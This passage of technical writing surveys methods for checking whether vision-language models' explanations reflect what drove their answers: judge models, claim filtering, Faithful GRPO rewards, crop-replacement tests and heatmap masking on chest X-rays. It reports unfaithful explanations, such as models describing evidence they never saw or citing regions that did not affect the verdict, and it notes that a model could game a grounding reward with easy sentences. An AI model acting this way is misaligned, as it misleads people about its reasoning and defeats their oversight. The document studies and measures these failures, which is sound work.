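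A judge also needs explicit instructions on how to separate observation from inference. An early judge used by Lee and colleagues accepted a reference to "security personnel" in an image that showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges, even though the people's jobs were an inference.

### How judges go wrong

A judge that is given the whole photograph may accept a claim because of something outside the cited region. If the detector boxes the mouth but the only blur is on the ear, the judge might accept "the edge is blurred". A judge that is given only the crop avoids this mistake, but it cannot check comparisons such as "the rest of the face is sharp". The developer can have claims about the box checked against the crop and comparisons checked against the whole image. Even then, the judge's label shows only that the description fits the crop, so some rewards include a separate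 score for whether the crop is relevant to the question.

Judges can also answer from general knowledge. Politicians often wear flag pins, so a judge may accept the claim about the pin without finding one in the image. A judge may also assume that written text says what it would normally say. In one example from Lee and colleagues' instructions to their judge, an explanation quotes a sign as "Turn your Clutter into Treasure!", but the sign in the AI-generated image has garbled words in the middle. They tell the judge to read such text exactly. Uppaal and colleagues have their judge describe the image before it labels anything, which raised its correlation with human annotators from 0.66 to 0.69. Also requiring a reason for every label lowered it to 0.65. These differences are small. A more direct test is to give the judge a photograph of someone else. If it still accepts the flag pin, it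 is probably not using the image.

A judge may share the detector's blind spots, especially if it is the same model. Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured how strongly models endorse their own mistakes. They had each model describe images, split the descriptions into claims, and then prompted the same model to answer whether each claim was true. Their score is

S = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where the probabilities are those of the model's first word. On photographs of everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 gave its true claims an average score of 0.86 and its false ones 0.66. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages were 0.93 and 0.77. Both models leaned towards accepting their own false claims, but the difference still carried information. LLaVA-1.5's score ranked a random true claim above a random false one 81.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CLIP, the separate image-text model described earlier.

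The last step, comparing the judge with people, needs a measure that allows for chance. Lee and colleagues compared their final judge, GPT-6 Astra, with the majority view of three people on 300 explanations:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 238 | 9 |
| Judge rejected | 33 | 20 |

The judge agreed with people on 258 explanations, or 86%. But a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 271, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

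κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A judge that accepts everything scores 0, and this one scores about 0.41. Lee and colleagues recommend the judge as a screening tool because people accepted 96% of the explanations it passed. The judge caught 20 of the 29 bad explanations but also rejected 33 good ones.

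### Filtering claims to meet an error target

Some developers need a limit on how many false claims reach the reader. Atabuzzaman and colleagues delete every claim whose score S falls below a threshold λ, and use 400 labelled images to choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α

R̂(λ) is the average share of false claims among those that remain in each description, n is the number of images, α is the target error rate, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With n = 400 and α = δ = 0.1, the square-root term is about 0.054, so the measured error must be at most 4.6%. The method tries up to 20,000 thresholds, and some could pass by luck. Correcting for this raises the guaranteed limit from 10% to 17%.

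On 100 test images of everyday scenes, the average error for LLaVA-1.5 was 5.4%, well below the limit. The method removed 97.4% of the false claims, but about 59% of the claims it removed were true. It removed every claim for 25% of the images, which count as having no errors. The average error for the rest was about 7.2%. Filtering with CLIP scores instead of LLaVA-1.5's own removed every claim for 57% of the images. But on images of birds, cars and dogs, filtering with CLIP scores removed every claim less often than filtering with LLaVA-1.5's own scores (61% of the images versus 78%).

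The guarantee holds only relative to the labels on the 400 images. GPT-5.4 supplied those labels for two of the three tasks, and one person who reviewed 372 of them agreed with 86%. Random labelling errors mainly make the filter stricter. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, the share of images with no claims left rose from 25% to 77%, and the error fell. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the method could treat a whole class of false claims as true.

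The guarantee also assumes that the model stays the same. A developer could rely on it to filter the finished detector's explanations, but using it in a training reward would require repeated recalibration because training changes the model.

### Errors in individual reasoning steps

Uppaal and colleagues applied a judge to each sentence of a chain-of-thought. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled sentences as perception, meaning a description of the image, or reasoning, then labelled each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful. In the terms used here, this measures support. Their main metric is the unfaithful perception rate:

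UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences

ThinkLite-VL, OpenVLThinker, MM-Eureka and Ocean-R1 are existing 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details, 7% to 12% of the sentences in which they described the image were wrong. OpenVLThinker had the highest answer accuracy (50.7%) but also the highest share of wrong descriptions (11.8%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest of both (30.7% and 6.9%). Answer accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether the models described the images correctly.

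To validate the judge, two of the researchers labelled 300 explanations. The judge's counts of unfaithful sentences had an intraclass correlation of 0.69 with theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.56 on science questions. The correlation compares only the number of unfaithful sentences in each explanation, so it could be high even if the judge and the researchers objected to different sentences.

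Uppaal and colleagues also tried to correct the errors with a procedure they call self-reflection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first unfaithful sentence, and the original model has up to three attempts to rewrite it. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the reasoning is complete.

| Model | Benchmark | UPR before and after | Accuracy before and after |
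|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

Errors fell sharply in every case, although 2,217 of the 5,532 sentences the procedure flagged were still wrong after three attempts. The models that detected the errors and scored the results come from the same family, so both may miss the same mistakes. This probably does not explain the whole improvement, since UPR on MMVP also fell to 2.1% when Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected the errors in ThinkLite-VL's reasoning.

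In that version, however, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%, even though the descriptions were almost as accurate as with Claude. Better descriptions were therefore not enough to improve the answers, and some of the gains with Claude may have come from using a stronger model to flag a weaker one's errors. When ThinkLite-VL was used to detect its own errors, UPR fell only to 6.5%.

### Groundedness, consistency and sensitivity

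Lee and colleagues combined a check for support with two other measures. Their models decide whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home", and explain why. Each explanation gets a score of 0 or 1 on three measures:

- Groundedness: GPT-6 Astra sees the image and judges whether it supports the explanation's central claims.
- Consistency: GPT-5 sees only the explanation and judges whether the model's answer follows from it.
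- Sensitivity: GPT-5 writes an instruction to weaken the evidence that the explanation cites, and an image editor carries it out. The score is 1 if the model becomes less confident in its original answer.

For an image I, an edited image I′, a message m and the original answer ŷ, the sensitivity score is 1 when

log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m) > 0

They compared three versions of each of four small models. The first had no extra training and was prompted to explain its answer. The second was trained with rewards for correct answers. The third was trained to imitate explanations by larger models, which had seen the correct answer before explaining it. Average groundedness was 61.5% for the prompted models, 67.6% for the rewarded ones and 79.3% for those trained by imitation. Imitation also improved consistency, by about 9 percentage points over the prompted models and 7 over the rewarded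 ones.

Sensitivity was highest in the untrained models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the sample explanations, which deliberately covered many visual details, taught the models to mention details that mattered less to their answers. If so, the training improved support but weakened disclosure. A forgery detector trained this way might correctly describe the lip, the shadow and the earring even if only the lip affected its verdict.

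The sensitivity score also has weaknesses. It counts any fall in confidence, however small, and people judged that only 74.9% of the edits changed the image's persuasiveness in the intended direction. Lee and colleagues ran controls with random edits and found that ignoring near-zero changes made little difference. Sensitivity is still the only one of the three measures that tests dependence.

### Rewarding supported explanations

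In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) turned checks of whether a model's reasoning is supported by the image and consistent with its answer into training rewards. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on spatial questions with ordinary GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and format. Over 1,000 training steps, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning did not lead to the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one response, the reasoning supported "lamp" but the answer was "box". Over a quarter of the model's claims about the images were wrong.

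They then added three scores:

- R_C, consistency, is 1 if a judge that sees only text finds that the answer follows from the reasoning, and 0 otherwise.
- R_S, semantic grounding, is the share of visual sentences that a judge with access to the image labels correct.
- R_G, spatial grounding, measures how well the model's boxes match target boxes. Missing and extra boxes both lower it.

R_C and R_S count only when the answer is correct. Otherwise the model could score well on both with a wrong answer, as long as its explanation was coherent and its descriptions were accurate.

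Instead of simply adding the scores to the reward, Kancheti and colleagues set minimum averages of 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for semantic grounding and 0.7 for spatial grounding. Each score k has a weight λ_k, which changes after every batch:

λ_k ← λ_k + 0.05 · (τ_k − c_k)

Here τ_k is the minimum and c_k the average in the latest batch, and the weight stays between 0 and 5. If average consistency is 0.80, its weight rises by 0.0075. Once consistency exceeds 0.95, the weight starts to fall. The method calculates a separate GRPO advantage for each score, so that no score dominates because of its scale, and adds them up:

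A = A_task + λ_C · A_C + λ_S · A_S + λ_G · A_G

The trained model had better reasoning and slightly better answers:

| Training method | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| R_C and R_G added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| R_C and R_G multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantages, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2% | 1.7% |

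Semantic grounding rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. Calculating separate advantages with fixed weights gave most of the benefit, so how the scores were combined mattered more than changing the weights. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter version also rose, from 61.3% to 62.4%.

These results show that a reward for support need not reduce accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about how many false claims remain. GPT-5.4, rather than the training judge, scored the final models, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned the training judge's quirks. But Kancheti and colleagues report judge validation only for the scoring of final answers, not for the labels on individual sentences. Even by GPT-5.4's labels, semantic grounding stayed below the 95% minimum, and it reached only 60.1% on MindCube, a difficult benchmark with several images per question. Because R_S is an average, a model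 can also raise it by adding sentences that are easy to support, such as a correct description of the politician's suit.

Consistency may have improved because the model learned to base its answer on its reasoning, or because it learned to produce reasoning that fits an answer already determined. The consistency judge's score is based only on the finished text, so it would be the same in both cases.

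The same limit applies to support, even with a perfect judge. If rollouts A and B in the earlier GRPO example both correctly describe the lip as blurred and draw the same box, Faithful GRPO would reinforce them equally, even though the blurred lip did not affect B's verdict.

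## Replacing or hiding the image evidence to see whether the answer changes

Replacing or hiding the cited image evidence can show whether a model's verdict depends on it, which scoring the output alone cannot. But the result depends heavily on what the tester replaces the evidence with, what other input the model receives, and how the tester counts a change in the verdict.

### The basic test and its choices

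The tester changes the cited region of the image, runs the model again and compares the answers. As a control, the tester does the same with an equal area elsewhere in the image. If the model zooms in, the tester can also keep the full image unchanged and replace only the enlarged crop that the model receives. The table lists the usual replacements.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
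|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or random noise | Everything in the region | The model may treat it as a technical error |
| Blur | Fine detail | Colour and outline remain, and may be enough for the answer |
| Random crop of the same image | The requested content | It may contain the target by chance |
| Crop that avoids the target | The requested content | Someone has to know where the target is |
| Edited version, such as a sharpened lip | One property | The editor may alter other things too |

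The right choice depends on the task. Blur is a poor replacement for the forgery detector, because a blurred mouth may itself look forged.

When a model zooms in several times, replacing every crop during the run lets the model react, for example by zooming in again, so the result mixes the loss of evidence with the reaction. Replaying the original run with different crops avoids this, but the model's later text still describes the original crops. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) rejected replays for this reason in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. In one experiment they replaced all crops during a live run, and in another they replaced a single crop and measured the model's preference between answers immediately afterwards.

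### Counting changed answers

Accuracy is the most common measure, but it can hide a large effect. Suppose the forgery detector judges 200 photographs and gets 150 right. The tester then replaces each crop of the mouth with a crop from elsewhere, and the detector gets 146 right. These invented results break down as follows:

| | Right with replaced crop | Wrong with replaced crop |
|---|---|---|
| Right with real crop | 138 | 12 |
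| Wrong with real crop | 8 | 42 |

Accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points, from 75% to 73%, but 20 answers (10%) changed between right and wrong. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only those 20. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the number of answers that went from wrong to right would follow a binomial distribution, and the exact two-sided p-value would be

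p = 2 · Σ C(20, k) / 2²⁰, summed over k = 0 to 8, ≈ 0.50

A fall of this size could easily be due to chance. With 20 changed answers, a p-value below 0.05 would require a split of at least 15 to 5.

The detector's answers can depend on the crops even if replacing them barely changes its overall accuracy, because crops may help on some photographs and mislead on others. But many models sample their answers at random, so some of the 20 changes in 200 answers (10%) may have happened even with the real crops. To estimate how many, the tester should run the detector a second time with the real crops. If 3 answers change in that second run, most of the 20 changes probably came from replacing the crops. If 19 change, random sampling could explain nearly all of them, and the test gives no evidence that the answers depend on the crops.

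### Random crops in six zooming models

Wang and colleagues tested six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. They describe a run with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what. The image I and question Q influence the model's request for a crop, T. The request determines the returned crop, O, and all of them can influence the answer, Y. The graph contains three kinds of path to the answer:

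- (I, Q) → Y: the model answers from the full image and the question.
- T → O → Y: the content of the crop influences the answer.
- T → Y: asking for a crop influences the answer, whatever the crop contains.

In the last path, a model could become more confident in its first guess simply because it has written that it will check.

Wang and colleagues intervened on this graph at three levels. At the policy level, they compared each model with and without the ability to zoom, using the same weights. At the trajectory level, they replaced every crop during the run with a random crop of the same shape from the same image. At the step level, they replaced one crop and kept everything before it fixed. The table shows the first two comparisons on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details.

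| Model | Accuracy without zooming | With real crops | With random crops | Runs that hit the 12-call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

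DeepEyes scored 0.5 points higher with random crops, a net difference of one question. In another example, when asked about a glove's material, DeepEyes wrote that it was probably rubber and zoomed in to confirm. The tester returned pure noise, but DeepEyes still described the glove's smooth, pliable texture and answered "rubber". The description may well be accurate, but DeepEyes could not have got it from the noise.

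Wang and colleagues found that DeepEyes scores 72.0% on HR-Bench 8K with zooming and 72.6% without it. In an earlier comparison by its developers, DeepEyes beat a model trained with text-only reasoning by 11.8 points on the same benchmark. That advantage therefore probably came from differences in training rather than from the crops DeepEyes receives when it answers.

Thyme's small change has a duller explanation. It made only about 0.1 crops per question, so on most questions there was nothing to replace.

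At the other extreme, Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points. The crops therefore affected the run, but much of the fall came from the model's response to them. Mini-o3 often detected that the crop did not match its request and tried again, which raised its average from 2.1 crops per question to 9.1. It reached the limit of 12 in 84.8% of runs, and a run that ended there without an answer counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to answer once the limit was reached. Mini-o3's accuracy rose to 36.6%, which was 51.2 points below its score with real crops. Qwen3-VL-8B's rose to 73.0%, 18.1 points below its score with real crops, so most of its 60.7-point fall in the first test came from runs that never produced an answer.

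The kind of replacement also made a large difference. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% with random crops and 61.8% with black ones. In the glove example, it treated the black crop as a display problem and went back to the full image. It had more trouble recovering from a plausible but irrelevant crop.

### Visual Evidence Gain

To isolate the effect of a single crop, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer. They stopped the run, inserted the marker that normally precedes an answer, and read the probabilities of the answer options. The probability gap is

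g(C) = P(correct answer | C) − P(strongest wrong answer | C)

where C is everything the model has received and written so far. They measured the gap before crop i, after the real crop, and after a random crop of the same shape. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) compares the two changes:

VEG_i = (g_i^real − g_{i−1}) − (g_i^random − g_{i−1}) = g_i^real − g_i^random

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forgery detector is judging a fake photograph. Before it receives a crop, it gives "fake" a probability of 0.60 and "real" 0.40, a gap of 0.20. The gap is 0.70 after it receives a crop of the mouth, and 0.30 if it receives a random crop instead. The mouth crop therefore raises the gap by 0.50 and the random crop raises it by 0.10, so the VEG is the difference, 0.40.

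For DeepEyes, subtracting the effect of random crops removes most of the apparent evidence that it uses the real ones. Real crops raised its gap by an average of 0.412 and random crops raised it by 0.359, leaving a VEG of 0.053. The VEG was within 0.01 of zero for 81% of DeepEyes's crops. But it was above 0.1 or below -0.1 for 13%, so some crops were relevant, even though replacing them changed accuracy by only one question.

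For Qwen3-VL-8B, random crops had almost no average effect, and the mean VEG was 0.198. The mean was 0.28 in runs that ended with a correct answer and −0.20 in runs that ended with a wrong one, where the real crops had pushed the model towards a wrong answer. A negative VEG is a failure of accuracy but still evidence that the model depends on the crops, so a test for dependence should use the VEG's absolute value.

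Measuring VEG requires access to the model's probabilities. A developer testing a closed model can still replace the crops and compare answers if the interface allows it. VEG is also a local measure, because the tester reads the probabilities before the model can write more reasoning about the crop.

### Sorting runs into groups

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort runs into four groups:

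- No-call: the model never zoomed in.
- Calling Without Looking: the gap was above 0.95 before the first crop, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- Looking Without Planning: at least one crop helped, but the model kept zooming after the gap passed 0.95 or hit the call limit.
- Calibrated: at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated |
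|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

They then calculated how much each group contributed to the accuracy gained by zooming. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6.9 points on V*. The Calibrated runs contributed 7.6 points, and the other groups slightly reduced the total. For Mini-o3, the Calibrated runs contributed 3.3 of the 5.5 points gained. They use the term "illusion of visual tool-use" for a benchmark score that rises because of a minority of runs, while the crops add little in most runs.

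The text of the runs gives some independent support for the grouping. In about 58% of Calling Without Looking runs, the model stated its final answer before it zoomed in, compared with about 28% of Calibrated runs.

However, VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, and the Calibrated group requires at least one crop with a positive VEG, so it is unsurprising that this group accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. If every crop in a run misled the model, all its VEGs are negative and the rule places the run in Calling Without Looking, even though the crops may have determined the answer. This is probably common among Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers, where the highest VEG in each run averaged −0.43. The percentages in that column are better read as runs where no crop helped than as runs where the model ignored its crops.

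Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning with rewards for the outcome alone produces these failures, because it reinforces correct runs equally whether or not they used their crops, like rollouts A and B in the GRPO example. But they did not train models that differ only in the reward. The six models also differ in architecture, data and tools, and "outcome-only" fits some of them only loosely, since the rewards for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner included bonuses for zooming in.

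### Questions that require the crop

V* may be too easy to show whether a model uses its crops, because every model in the table answered at least 80% of the questions without zooming. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions that a model should not be able to answer from one look at the whole image. The images show crowded scenes such as streets, bookcases and maps. In 99% of them, the target occupies at most 1% of the area.

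The experiment covered nine models and, in one condition, replaced every crop with a black image of the same size. The table shows results for four of the models, with the same test on V* for comparison.

| Model | VisualNeedle, question only | Full image, no crops | Black crops | Real crops | V*, black crops | V*, real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.67% | 16.33% | 12.00% | 56.00% | 84.29% | 97.38% |
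| GPT-5.4 | 6.33% | 14.33% | 8.33% | 31.22% | 75.92% | 97.38% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 8.33% | 17.89% | 15.33% | 31.78% | 86.39% | 91.62% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.67% | 8.33% | 7.67% | 11.44% | 85.34% | 92.67% |

When the crops were black, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56.00% to 12.00% on VisualNeedle, and GPT-5.4 fell from 31.22% to 8.33%. On V*, however, all nine models kept at least 75.92%. The same model can therefore appear to rely heavily on its crops for one set of questions and hardly at all for another, so a finding such as "DeepEyes does not use its crops" should always name the benchmark.

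Black crops also hurt accuracy more than having no crops. GPT-5.4 scored 14.33% when it could not zoom, 6 points more than with black crops, so its real crops added about 17 points over the full image, rather than the 23 points measured against black crops. The effect is clearer in one result on HR-Bench, where Qwen3.5-Plus scored 90.5% with real crops, 38.5% with black ones and 47.5% from the question alone. A model that does worse with the full image and black crops than with no image has been disrupted, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much it relied on the missing content. Chen and colleagues ran the black-crop test only once per model, so small differences may be due to chance, but the main ones are far too large for that.

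A model can also depend on a crop without reading it correctly. GPT-5.4 received a crop containing the whole target in 77.0% of runs, almost as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.8%), but answered far fewer questions correctly. It found the target after an average of 2.2 crops and then made nearly ten more.

With crops, Qwen3-VL-235B correctly answered 26 questions it had got wrong without them, but got 17 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The net improvement was only 9 questions out of 300 (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.22), but 43 answers, about one in seven, changed between right and wrong. Some of those changes probably came from random sampling.

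### What training with a zoom tool teaches

If crops contribute little in many runs, it is unclear what models learn from being trained to zoom. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, with a reward for correct answers alone, to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. They tested 21 checkpoints of each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

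The improvement with the tool since the start of training, f_w(t), splits into two parts:

f_w(t) = f_wo(t) + Δ_tool(t)

Here f_wo(t) is the improvement without the tool, and Δ_tool(t) is the change in the tool's effect. Ma and colleagues added up the absolute value of each term over training. The tool term made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, so the models could use most of what they learned even when they could not zoom.

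A control supports this. Two other models went through the same training but never had the tool. When tested without it, they did about as well as the models trained with it (64.4% vs. 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% vs. 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

These percentages describe what changed during training, so they do not measure how much the finished models depend on their crops. Qwen3-VL already scored higher with the tool than without it when training began. Even if it had relied fully on its crops throughout training, Δ_tool could have been close to zero.

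Ma and colleagues also separated the benefits of the tool from its costs:

tool effect = (errors corrected after a crop + errors corrected without one) − (correct answers lost after a crop + correct answers lost without one)

The analysis includes terms without a crop because just describing the tool in the prompt can change an answer. Over training, both models lost fewer correct answers. The number of errors corrected after a crop stopped growing in Qwen2.5-VL and fell in Qwen3-VL, partly because the models had fewer errors left to correct and the remaining ones were harder. Ma and colleagues conclude that training taught the models to avoid errors caused by the tool more than it taught them to use the tool well.

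They inspected 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong after zooming in. In 52 cases the crop showed the wrong place. In 37 it showed enough for a person to answer, but the model answered wrongly. The other 10 were still hard to read when enlarged. A reward for pointing to the right region would address the first group but would not directly help with the second. When Ma and colleagues added a simple bonus for using the tool, it mainly changed how often the models zoomed in.

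Their results show that a higher score after training with a zoom tool is weak evidence that the model has learned to use its crops. The results do not test Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation, because all of the main runs used the same reward.

### When the answer does not change

If a model gives the same answer after a crop is replaced, the answer may not have depended on that crop. But the answer can also stay the same because the full image is still visible, the model was already certain, or other evidence was enough.

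Take a detector that zooms in on the mouth. If the tester replaces the crop, the mouth is still there in the full photograph, only smaller. The tester can separate the two by also covering the mouth in the full photograph. Suppose this gives the following invented probabilities of "fake":

| | Mouth visible in the full photograph | Mouth covered in the full photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Real crop of the mouth | 0.94 | 0.92 |
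| Crop of another area | 0.93 | 0.30 |

Replacing the crop alone changes almost nothing, but removing the mouth from both the crop and the full image lowers the probability to 0.30, so the verdict clearly depends on the mouth. The sentence about the lip may therefore be a faithful explanation even though the model didn't need the zoom. Crop replacement tests whether the model needed the enlarged view, but testing whether it needed the region's content requires removing that content everywhere. This test also needs the usual control of covering an equal area elsewhere.

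Access to the full image probably does not fully explain DeepEyes's result. On VisualProbe, a harder benchmark, it scored 42.9% with real crops, 42.9% without zooming and 44.2% with random crops. The full image was not enough for most of those questions, and the crops still did not help. DeepEyes may not have used the crops, or may have zoomed in on the wrong places.

Effects can also be hard to see when the model is already certain. In 64% of the cases where Qwen3-VL-8B requested a crop, its probability gap was already above 0.95, so the crop could barely raise it. The average VEG was about zero in those cases and 0.55 in the others. Odds show changes near certainty more clearly than probabilities do. If replacing the mouth lowers the probability of "fake" from 0.999 to 0.990, the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1. The tester can also report results separately for cases where the model was uncertain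 before it received the crop.

Redundancy, as in the earlier example of the blurred lip and the bookshelf, is the hardest to rule out. A tester who suspects it can remove several regions together, but ten regions already have 45 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The second clue may also be something the tester has not thought of, such as the file format.

A developer can make a null result more informative by choosing examples that the model gets wrong without the evidence. A positive control, such as a photograph where the only sign of forgery is in the mouth, also helps confirm that the test can detect dependence on the evidence.

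### Testing the heatmap itself

Unlike the regions and crops discussed so far, whose content the tester can replace, a heatmap is itself supposed to show which areas mattered to the model, by making them bright. If the heatmap is wrong, an explanation can describe it perfectly and still mislead. Suppose the forgery detector's heatmap is brightest over the mouth, and its explanation is "the verdict rests mainly on the mouth, where the lip is blurred". A checker could confirm both the brightness and the blur. But if covering the bookshelf changes the verdict and covering the mouth does not, the explanation is still wrong.

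Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heatmaps from vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They made the main heatmaps from the models' attention to each part of the image. To find out which areas mattered, they divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, covered one of the 256 patches at a time with grey, and recorded

δ = m_original − m_covered

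where m is the margin by which the model preferred its answer. A large positive δ means that the patch supported the answer. They then compared the two maps using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the maps rank the patches identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

| Model | ρ between attention and effect of covering |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 |
| MedGemma-4B, limited fine-tuning | −0.050 |
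| MedGemma-4B, full fine-tuning | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 × 8 grid) | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

The negative correlations are small, so the attention maps gave almost no information about which patches mattered and did not reliably show what the models ignored. On a second dataset, the three MedGemma models had weak positive correlations of 0.05 to 0.06.

LLaVA-RAD's attention correlated slightly with the effect of covering patches, but this is no better evidence of faithfulness, because covering patches had almost no effect. The model gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. A heatmap can be a useful explanation only if the model uses the image, so a tester should check this before comparing maps.

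Three common methods other than raw attention also had negative correlations for every MedGemma model. One of them, integrated gradients, estimates each pixel's contribution from the model's sensitivity to it. Two more methods had correlations close to zero. As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested heatmaps from two ordinary image classifiers trained on chest X-rays. These heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines far better than chance, so the measures of location could detect a good heatmap.

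When only one small patch is covered at a time, hiding part of an enlarged heart may change nothing because the heart spans many patches and the rest remain visible. This redundancy makes the map of effects noisy, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. The evidence that these heatmaps are untrustworthy is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models use any particular area.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, avoided single patches by working with whole regions that experts had marked. For six models, they kept only the questions that passed three checks:

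- The model answered correctly.
- It changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region.
- It kept its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image.

The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 cases in which there is good reason to think the answer depended on the marked region. Only 2.3% of questions passed the filter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the model answered directly, and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from it. Some of the rejected answers probably depended on the region too, because poor edits and redundant evidence would also make a case fail.

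Even on the remaining cases, eleven existing methods for finding the important region did badly. One of them, gradient-weighted attention, almost always covered the whole box the expert had marked, but mostly by highlighting nearly the entire X-ray. On one of the three datasets, only 7.7% of the highlighted area was inside the box.

Xiong and colleagues propose an alternative called MedFocus. It locates 11 named anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and blacks out a box around each. It then measures how much less likely the original output becomes:

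Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | original image) − log p(y_t | image with region c hidden))

Here y_t is the t-th token of the output, and both probabilities are also conditioned on the question and the earlier tokens. MedFocus reports the region, or predefined group of regions, with the largest Δ_c. If hiding a region or group never lowers the probability of the output by more than a quarter, MedFocus reports the whole image.

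MedFocus's average overlap (IoU) with the expert boxes was 37.9%. Three of the existing methods reached 25% to 26% after Xiong and colleagues tuned them. The comparison somewhat favors MedFocus, since both it and the benchmark define importance by removing regions. But this also makes MedFocus appealing to a developer who wants to reward a detector for citing the right region, because it intervenes on the image and chooses regions partly by whether the answer depends on them. In a control, hiding the chosen region lowered the probability of the original answer far more than hiding a region of the same size elsewhere.

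Blacking out a box also identified the marked regions better than realistic editing did, with an average overlap of 37.9% compared with 32.3%. This is likely partly because an editor can leave traces of the evidence in place. The advantage may not hold for the forgery detector, because an image with a black rectangle over the mouth is obviously altered.

### Findings that remain after the evidence is hidden

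Hiding part of the image can test the explanation as well as the answer. If a model still describes a finding when the part of the image where it would appear is hidden, the description did not come from that part. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) applied this test to models that write step-by-step interpretations of chest X-rays. They blacked out the region relevant to each finding and counted how often the model still reported it.

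| Model | Finding still reported |
|---|---|
| CheXthought-VLM, trained on radiologists' reasoning and visual attention | 4% |
| CheXthought-CoT, trained on radiologists' reasoning only | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the model both were trained from | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 47.4% |

MedGemma 1.5 still reported a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in 75% of the cases where the relevant area was blacked out. When Sharma and colleagues gave the four models no image, all of them reported abnormalities every time. Training on radiologists' reasoning therefore made the reports more sensitive to a hidden region, but it did not teach the models to detect a missing image.

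The rates need a baseline because a model that rarely reports a finding will also rarely report it after masking. In a separate test on two other datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was correct on only 4.3% of X-rays with abnormalities, so its 19.6% may make it look more dependent on the image than it is. A better measure would take only cases where the model reported the finding in the original image and compare hiding the relevant region with hiding an equal area elsewhere.

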